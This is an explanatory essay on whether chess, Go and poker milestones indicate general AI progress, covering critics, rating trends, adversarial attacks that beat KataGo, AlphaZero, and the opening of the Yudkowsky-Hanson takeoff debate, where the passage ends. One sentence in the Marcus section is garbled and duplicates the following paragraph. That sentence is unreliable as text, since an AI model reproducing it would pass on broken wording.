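# Are game-playing milestones in chess, Go and poker good indicators of general AI progress?

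## What a game win measures, and the argument that it is not intelligence

IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the programs Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em poker between 2017 and 2019. After each win, some people claimed that machines had moved closer to general AI, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, while others replied that a machine had become good at only one game.

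People disagree partly about what a win should indicate. It might indicate that the winning program can do other things, that the method behind it will work on other tasks, or how fast AI as a whole is moving. A win can indicate one of these without the others. Deep Blue could only play chess, but such a program could still come from a widely useful method, or arrive ten years before anyone expected it and so be evidence of the field's pace. The best-known objection, that winning at a game does not show intelligence, applies mostly to what else the program can do, less to the method, and hardly at all to the pace.

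### Ratings, hidden cards and the appeal of games

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number that has meaning only in comparison with other players' numbers. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and the expected score is 1/1.32, or about 76 percent. A lead of 400 gives about 91 percent. Only the difference enters the formula, so a rating carries no information about how hard the game is or what a player does in order to win. It also assumes that strength lies along a single line: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C more easily still.

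Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole state of the game. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. A chess program can look ahead from the position on the board and mostly ignore how the players got there. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what cards the opponent may hold and what they will infer from the bet. If a player bets only on good cards, opponents soon learn that a bet means a good hand, so a strong strategy has to include bluffs at the right rate.

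Games attracted researchers because their rules, legal moves and goals are fixed and fully stated in advance. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, recounts that Claude Shannon made this case in 1950, in the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon argued that chess has sharply defined moves and a sharply defined goal, and that the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless. A program could in principle find the perfect move by listing every line of play and working back from the endings, but there are far too many lines to list. By Ensmenger's averages, a master-level game has 84 turns with 38 legal moves on each, which makes more than 10^130 lines. *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, also proposed using chess to quantify how far AI still was from its aims, because human players had been rating one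 another for forty years.

### The fruit fly of AI

Chess has been called "the drosophila of AI", after the fruit fly that Thomas Hunt Morgan bred for his work in genetics. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", often gets the credit for the phrase, but he attributed it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, recalled that Kronrod may have used it in about 1966, during a telegraph match between Stanford and a Moscow physics institute, to answer physicists who resented losing computer time to chess. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965 and traces its first appearance in print to Herbert Simon in 1973. The phrase therefore began as a defence of spending computer time on chess, and the defence was reasonable. Nobody needs better fruit flies, but they are useful for research because a generation takes two weeks and thousands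 of them fit in a bottle.

Researchers study fruit flies for what they teach about other animals. By that standard, McCarthy already thought in 1989 that computer chess had failed. The people working on it were sportsmen or makers of commercial chess machines, and neither group had much reason to publish how its programs worked.

Deep Blue's win in May 1997, by 3½ to 2½ over six games, did not change McCarthy's mind. The machine won by searching through sequences of moves and replies, examining on the order of a hundred million positions a second with the help of special-purpose chips. It scored the positions at the end of these sequences with an evaluation function that its engineers had tuned, then worked backwards on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* a month later, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to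 what genetics would have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing. There would be some science in it, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy objected that chess programs neglected methods human players rely on. People discard most moves without examining them, apply lessons from one position to similar ones, and divide the board into parts that they analyse more or less separately. Early programs had versions of the first two habits, but programmers dropped them once raw computing power gave better results in tournaments. (McCarthy later noted that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.) He asked readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where people would play almost as well as before but programs like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply. He proposed holding tournaments under severe limits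 on computation, perhaps one second a move on a single design of machine, so that winning would again require ideas.

McCarthy's complaint was about how people pursued the win, and he never held that chess was a bad subject. Ensmenger, a historian, reaches a similar conclusion, that work on chess produced hundreds of papers and thousands of programs but little fundamental theory.

### The AI effect

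Shannon predicted in 1950 that a chess-playing machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Most chose to narrow it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new feat, such as playing good checkers, with "that's not thinking". This habit is called the AI effect, and AI researchers had it too. *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1991), published six years before Kasparov's defeat, complained that the AI community had stopped appreciating chess, partly because brute force worked.

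Whether this is moving the goalposts depends on what people believed beforehand. In the case of chess, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1973 that the game involves planning, means-ends analysis, complex perception and memory, and several kinds of learning. Human players do use these abilities. The assumption was that a machine would need them too, but Deep Blue reached champion level with very few of them. Anyone who stopped treating chess as proof of intelligence after 1997 had therefore learned something about chess. Critics can more fairly be accused of bad faith if they wait for each result before deciding what it is worth, and they can avoid the charge by stating in advance what would count.

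### Chollet: skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, starts from why we are impressed by people who play chess well. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill with some general ability to learn, and could have used that ability to acquire other skills. This inference depends on how humans acquire the skill, so it fails for a machine that acquired it differently.

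A developer can give a program skill without general ability by building in knowledge or by supplying data. Deep Blue's engineers put their own understanding of chess into the program. Chollet illustrates the use of data with a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, such a table could "solve" any video game, but it would fail in situations even slightly different from those it had stored. He also cites a real program, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

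If a system can reach any level of skill given enough knowledge or data, its skill level alone is no evidence of its ability to generalize. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, his formula covers a range of tasks. For each task on which the system reaches a given skill level, it divides the difficulty of the generalization by the sum of the prior knowledge and experience the system used. Deep Blue does very badly on such a measure. AlphaZero does better because it learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) through self-play, but it needed millions of games to do so. A proper test would use tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen. Chollet published one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is a set of visual puzzles.

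Even if most of this argument is right, game wins may still be evidence of general progress. Skill matters in its own right. Chollet grants that performance is the right measure when one only wants the specified task done, and a system able to do most human work would matter a great deal however inefficient its training had been. He also attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the engineers who wrote it. But suppose those engineers find a method that produces skill in one field after another, with less effort each time. The method is then general even if every program it produces is narrow, and examining any single program would not reveal this. A game win can therefore be decent evidence about the method even when it is poor evidence about the program that won. Chollet remarked that, to his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been applied outside board games, but that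 was an observation about 2019, and his argument does not depend on it.

Other critics dispute the definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether such a broad concept can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

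The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games. Chollet (2026) and his co-authors introduced it in March 2026 as a set of unfamiliar turn-based environments without instructions, in which the player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is. People could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by those two systems and reported their scores as 0.43 and 0.18 percent. A common failure was to understand the local effect of an action but misunderstand the game as a whole. By July the best verified score had risen from 0.51 percent at launch to 7.78 percent.

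So on a test built to Chollet's own specification, language models (networks trained to predict text, the basis of today's general-purpose AI) raised their best score about fifteenfold in four months but were still far below the human level in July. It is not always easy to tell how much of such a gain comes from the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, left the models unchanged but had them follow a new procedure, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and plans with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent without this procedure and 95.35 percent with it. The procedure could count as prior knowledge from the developers or as a general method of inquiry that any scientist would recognize, and applying Chollet's definition requires deciding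 which it is. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also says that its tests must advance as AI does. A critic could see the AI effect in that, although the definition behind the tests has not changed since 2019.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that Chollet does not object to games as such. A game can measure what he wants to measure if nobody has prepared for it, but developers had decades to prepare for chess and Go, so those games cannot.

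### Marcus and Mitchell: the world is not a board

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell see the problem more in the kind of task. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) responded to DeepMind's statement that its Go program had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He listed what the programmers had built in: the rules, the structure of the board, a tree search that the program had not learned, and network layers suited to patterns that recur in different places on the board. For Go, they had also added a way to exploit the board's rotations and reflections, which they left out for chess because it would have made the program worse. Because Atari video games posed different problems, DeepMind's earlier program for them had no tree search and no built-in game rules.

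Marcus concluded from this that the wins suggest the same mechanisms will do well at other two-player games with perfect information, no chance and a strict winner and loser, but are weaker evidence about games less like these. Poker needed a different, though related, set of built-in structures. The board game Diplomacy requires players to form coalitions, and so to have some grasp of other people's minds, and charades requires acting and language as well. He added that AlphaZero, unlike a human Go player, could not answer questions about the board or play to lose on purpose.

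The conclusion about the program seems right to me-free inspection of its design, but his forecast about the method was less secure.

AlphaZero's design supports what Marcus said about the program, but his prediction about the method has held up less well. He thought DeepMind would probably need a broader set of built-in machinery to cover both Atari and board games. In 2020 the company's MuZero played Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by learning a model of each game instead of relying on built-in rules. It kept the tree search, so Marcus was not entirely wrong.

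In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) places game wins in a longer history of overconfidence about AI. She borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement on a narrow task is progress towards general AI. Commentators had hailed Deep Blue as such a first step. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell also argues that people judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people. DeepMind's researchers had counted Go among "the most challenging of domains", and she asks for whom it is challenging. Seeing, walking down a crowded pavement and holding a conversation feel easy because they rely on abilities that evolved long ago. The closed world of a game requires almost none of these abilities, or of the common sense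 that people use in situations nobody has specified.

Mitchell's warning is sound, but it does not distinguish the narrow successes that lead toward general intelligence from those that do not. Alongside Deep Blue, her examples include a description of the language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence", and models of that kind now underlie the most general AI systems. The way to find out whether a narrow success leads further is to follow what happens to its method.

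### Weak players who beat superhuman programs

A series of experiments on Go gives reason to question even what all these critics assume, that the programs are at least very good at their game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network during training but not look inside it.

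The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. The team blocked that trick and trained again. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. This attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits" a move (a measure of how much it searches), a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. At ten million visits, which take over an hour of computation per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

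Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Under the Elo formula, its 97 percent score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, and KataGo is far stronger than any amateur. No set of Elo ratings can fit all these results. A person can also carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an enormous head start.

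KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. This stopped the old attacker from winning, but after further training the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Search by the defended program (visits per move) | New attacker's win rate |
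|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and protecting against any one fixed attacker was easy. But that protection did not carry over to the next variant of the attack, even when a human player would hardly notice the difference. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only its equal may never reach such positions. McCarthy had expected that programmers working on Go would have to work out how people divide a board into parts. The networks seem to have learned a substitute, which works in almost all positions but fails on rings of stones.

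The comparison is unfair in one respect, because no human champion has had to face an opponent that could practise without limit against a frozen copy of them. People might also have blind spots that such practice would expose. But a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo did not reliably learn to do so from a great many examples. Poker programs may be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues note that wins over poker professionals relied on a different technique, counterfactual regret minimization. It aims for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, whereas self-play in Go rewards beating the current opponent.

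## Rating trends in chess and Go, and whether AlphaGo broke them

Even a program with an odd weakness can be rated, and the ratings of successive programs show how fast a field is improving. If progress is steady for decades, the year a program passes the human champion depends mostly on how good the champion is, and anyone who has followed the ratings learns little from the win. A win well ahead of the trend is more informative, but what it means depends on why it came early.

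### Fifty points a year, one stone a year

Much of the evidence comes from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Grace wanted to know what might happen after human-level AI arrives, rather than when it will arrive. Once minds are software, they can improve as quickly as their algorithms do, so she examined how quickly algorithms had improved and whether the gains came smoothly or in jumps. Her six domains included games, factoring large numbers and simulating physics.

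The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. By the Elo formula, the best program in a given year would score about 57 percent against the previous year's best and about 95 percent against the best from ten years earlier. Grace's data came largely from groups that play programs against each other and publish the ratings. The longest series, from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, rises fairly smoothly at 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. For earlier decades she had rougher estimates, such as the figure in the Dr. Dobb's article of about 40 points a year since 1960.

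Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, though the evidence is poorer than for chess. Early programs seldom entered human tournaments, so their ratings are informed guesses. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, an annual computer Go contest, also played strong teenagers with a handicap in its favour. The handicap programs needed to win fell by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change during another three years. Later programs played people on KGS, an online Go server, where the program Zen rose by nearly one dan a year.

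Grace advised treating many of these estimates as optimistic, because people notice and report the problems on which progress is fast. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work. She expected progress on well-defined metrics to overstate "the progress we care about", and chess and Go ratings are among the best-defined metrics. Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the choice of scale. When a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, but its Elo rating rises only linearly.

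*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found that the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's win, contain no jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. However, the Swedish testers use standard hardware and Deep Blue had special-purpose chips, so their list cannot show whether Deep Blue was ahead of its time. The largest jump in the Swedish ratings was worth four years and came in 2008, when the testers adopted faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware, so the new program must account for part of the 2008 jump.

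Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, starting before 1987 and ending in 2017. She chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and a version revealed in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the human champions, whose level doesn't seem to be a special point for programs. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace gives the best rating as 3558 in July 2020 and knows of no particular upper bound.

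### How much came from faster computers

These trends reflect both better programs and faster machines. To isolate the effect of the programs, Grace compared old and new ones on the same hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006, was rated about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware, and 256 points below Komodo, the leading program on the same number of processors in 2013. The gap with Komodo implies that software alone added around 37 points a year, most of the usual annual gain of 50. But nearly all of the improvement came in a single jump, so this rate is a poor guide to other periods.

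In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson ran the opposite experiment, keeping the program the same and changing the speed. He played versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Each extra level of search, which takes roughly a sixfold increase in speed, added about 200 rating points until the program reached a rating of 2000, and fewer after that. Two chess writers, David Levy and Monty Newborn, found that 200 points a level would explain all the progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace thought this implausible because it would mean software contributed nothing in eleven years. She estimated that hardware supplied about half the gains, which is between these results, and called the evidence very noisy.

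For Go, Grace used other people's experiments, which measured how the ratings of programs such as Pachi and MoGo rose as their computation was repeatedly doubled. In the middle of the range, a doubling added about 100 rating points, and each further doubling added less. She converted this into a roughly 65 percent chance that a program would beat the same program with half the computing power. She considered this consistent with hardware supplying about half the progress in Go too. DeepMind's researchers later equated one amateur dan with about 230 points. At that rate, gaining half a dan a year requires a little more than one doubling a year, whereas computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* has processor power doubling every two years. Programmers also moved to larger machines for important tournaments, which may make up some of the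 difference.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Chess programs score a position with an evaluation function, but nobody had managed to write a good one for Go, so from the mid-2000s the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search instead. The program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, counts how often each side wins, and gives more playouts to the moves that have done well so far. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level.

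*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind added two neural networks to tree search. One of them, the policy network, gives a probability to every legal move in a position. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong KGS players, and predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time, up from a previous best of 44 percent. DeepMind then improved a copy by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself. Without search, this copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations a move.

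The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on complete human games failed at first. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. The researchers solved this by generating about 30 million self-play games and taking only one position from each.

The search combines the two. In each simulation the program moves down the tree of possible continuations, always choosing the move with the highest

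Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the program has already tried it. The search therefore begins with moves a strong human would consider and shifts towards the ones that work. When it reaches a new position, it scores it as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

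where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick playout to the end of the game. DeepMind set λ to ½, which gives both equal weight. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most. Curiously, the network that imitated humans worked better as the source of P than the stronger self-play copy did. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

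In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) reports that tens of millions of people watched online.

### Forecasts from similar data

The Fan Hui result surprised many specialists. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon" (Conn, 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*). Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the feat was at least a decade away. But some forecasts had been much closer.

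| Forecaster | When | Basis | Expected date of top-level play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Extrapolated trend | About 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Judgement | About a decade away |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | Extrapolated trend | "About a decade" |
| Michael Bowling, computer poker researcher | Early 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |

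Three of these come second-hand from Miles Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published between the two matches. Bostrom's comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he noted that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 and that programs were improving by about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Yamashita extended a trend over much the same years but got four years instead of ten. If both forecasts were based on a gain of about a dan a year, they must have differed in how far programs still had to go. Amateur ranks do not extend neatly to the world champion, because professional ranks are closer together. On the Elo scale in DeepMind's paper, 6-dan programs stood at about 1,900, and Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500. That gap is worth about seven amateur dan, so at a dan a year programs would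 close it in 2019 counting from 2012, or in 2022 counting from 2015. The starting year matters because the trend had stalled. Zen reached 6 dan by 2012, and the versions of Zen and Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested in 2015 were still at that rank.

Yamashita's date was nearly right, although the trend behind it had not held. ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* says that Monte Carlo programs had stopped improving and that extra processing power made little difference. Grace's figures suggest diminishing returns more than a complete halt, but either would have made a ten-year forecast reasonable in 2014.

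By March 2016 much of the surprise had passed. Lee Sedol predicted he would win 4–1, but just before the match, forecasters on two public sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 65 percent.

### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs made progress in algorithms look greater than it was. One or two people or a small university group had built most Go programs, while 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, including experts on both Go and computer Go. They had a large set of human games to train on and far more hardware than any earlier Go program had reportedly used. Neural networks were also improving Go programs elsewhere. A Facebook program had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached the 7-dan range in January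 2016.

Brundage's best evidence was DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different machines. Its rating rose from about 2,200 on the smallest configuration to well over 3,000 on the largest. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)), or 99 percent, so hardware alone raised the program from strong amateur to professional level. Brundage suggested that the range of human skill may be fairly narrow, so a program could cross it in one leap if someone built it after enough cheap hardware had accumulated.

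The details of the test weaken this a little.

| Processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

More than half of the climb came from increasing the number of GPUs from one to two. Later gains were modest: going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points, not much more than one amateur dan. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui using a cluster with 176 GPUs, not the largest one. DeepMind's scale put Fan Hui at 2908, so by these ratings he would have been an even match for AlphaGo on a single machine. For the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind improved the networks and the search and switched to its own specialised chips, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

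Hardware also helped little without the new method. With both networks switched off, AlphaGo's single machine rated only 1457, below the 1929 that Crazy Stone reached on fewer processors. AlphaGo's playouts contained less Go knowledge than its rivals' did, so this comparison understates what the old method could do. With the networks on, the same machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It led Crazy Stone by 961 points, or about four dan, and the match cluster led by about five. At the old rate of a dan a year, AlphaGo was therefore roughly four or five years ahead of the previous best programs, which is well short of a decade but still a clear break from the trend.

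Brundage's adjustments are right for measuring progress in algorithms, but not for predicting when machines will be able to do something, because a well-funded laboratory can bring the date forward. The Go trend reflected what small teams could do, so it was a poor guide to what would happen when Google took an interest. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) gives another example, from Atari games. Brundage had correctly predicted a median score of 400 to 500 percent of human level, but the system that reached 434 percent used far more computation than its predecessors, and the best result with comparable resources was 223 percent. He thought that forecasts should state the effort, data and hardware they assume.

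He also distinguished general methods from general systems. He regarded deep reinforcement learning as a fairly general method because it had already worked on Atari games and in robotics with little tuning for each task, but each system it produced was specialised. He wrote that progress towards "general approaches for building narrow systems" need not mean much progress towards building general ones, which would have to carry what they learn from one task to another. AlphaGo's method also used some knowledge of Go, since its playouts relied on hand-designed features.

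### Yudkowsky's reading

On the day of the Fan Hui announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took this as evidence against the view that progress always follows a smooth curve. He also wrote that he had earlier named such a result, from a neural algorithm, as a warning sign that the time left before general AI might be short, and that Deep Blue had not been such a sign. Human masters play Go largely by intuition, and he took neural networks' ability to do something similar as evidence that human intelligence is not very complicated and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations.

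Yudkowsky's figure of a decade for AlphaGo's jump is not a reliable measurement. He attributed it to DeepMind's researchers, but they had reported what people expected, not a trend in ratings. By their own figures, the jump was about half a decade. That is still large enough to count against the strongest claims that progress is smooth, and Yudkowsky's main point does not depend on a full decade.

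The harder problem for Yudkowsky is that Brundage could attribute the same jump to a large team with a lot of hardware. If that explanation is enough, AlphaGo's early arrival is weak evidence about how complicated human intelligence is, and Yudkowsky's case depends on what the networks had learned to do. The evidence on that point was more favourable to him, because a network with no search could beat a 2-dan program. But results in Go alone could not show whether similar networks would do as well on problems unlike Go, which was the test of his reading.

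### A Sputnik moment for China?

AlphaGo may also have changed the pace of AI by attracting money and political attention. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called its victories China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, comparing them to the Soviet satellite that spurred the United States into the space race. In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That month, two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

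The timing of China's national AI plan is weaker evidence of AlphaGo's influence than it looks. The State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and government agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. Officials are also unlikely to have drafted so broad a national plan in the two months after Ke Jie lost. The professors' account makes it plausible that AlphaGo added urgency and perhaps funding to an effort China had already begun.

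## Whether methods built for games worked elsewhere

AlphaGo might have been strong for reasons that apply only to Go. It had learned from millions of human positions, its playouts used hand-designed Go features, and few other problems offer both. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had tested this possibility itself, first by training a version without human games and then by applying the method to other games.

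### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as simpler than AlphaGo, with one network instead of two, only the stones on the board as input, and no playouts.

The network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses both to look ahead. Because looking ahead exposes mistakes, the moves the search settles on are usually better than the network's first choices. After each game, the program adjusts the network to reduce

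(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here v is the predicted result, z the actual one, p the network's move probabilities and π the probabilities that came out of the search. The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner, and the second when it disagreed with the search. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, came first in DeepMind's internal tournament.

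| Program | Used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3055 |

Master used the same new algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept human data and features. It achieved most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over AlphaGo Lee, so giving up human games added little strength. The experiment showed that AlphaGo Zero did not need those games, which matters more for problems where no expert records exist.

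AlphaZero followed two months later, without the parts that were specific to Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Chess suits such a network less well than Go does, since pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Against the shogi champion Elmo, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8.

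The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so in Brundage's terms only the method was general. Generating the training games took 5,000 specialised chips. Chess, shogi and Go also all have two players, perfect information and known rules, so success in them left open whether the method would work elsewhere. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine (2018) that he doubted AlphaZero's ideas would generalize readily.

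### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from the wins. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He names two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with self-play learning added to search. Sutton sees the pattern again in speech recognition and computer vision. McCarthy regretted that tournament chess had pushed out ideas about human thinking, but Sutton thinks the mistake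 was trying to program such ideas.

The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue evaluated chess positions with about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One, which gave a rook partial credit for standing behind a pawn that could capture, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, Sutton could be right about which methods win "ultimately" without helping to predict which will win in the next five years.

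Chess and Go also come with perfect simulators. A program that knows the rules can work out exactly what follows from any move, play millions of games at almost no cost, and know for certain who won. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) observes that exploiting a loophole does no harm in chess, because the rules are airtight, whereas most organisations struggle to define good work, let alone measure everything that goes into it. A company also cannot run its next year a million times to see which plan does best. MuZero removes part of this difficulty by learning its own model of each game, so its search doesn't need the rules, but it still needs a game it can play over and over.

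The objection applies more to self-play than to Sutton's claim about computation. Speech recognition has no simulator, but learning from large amounts of recorded data worked. Language models also learn from recorded data, in the form of human writing, though Sutton is unsure whether they fit his claim. Rogers (2026) quotes him saying that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge."

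### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a single simple tool

AlphaGo Zero also came up in an older argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a sudden takeoff in which one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson expected broad ability to require a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts built by many companies, which would keep any single project from pulling far ahead.

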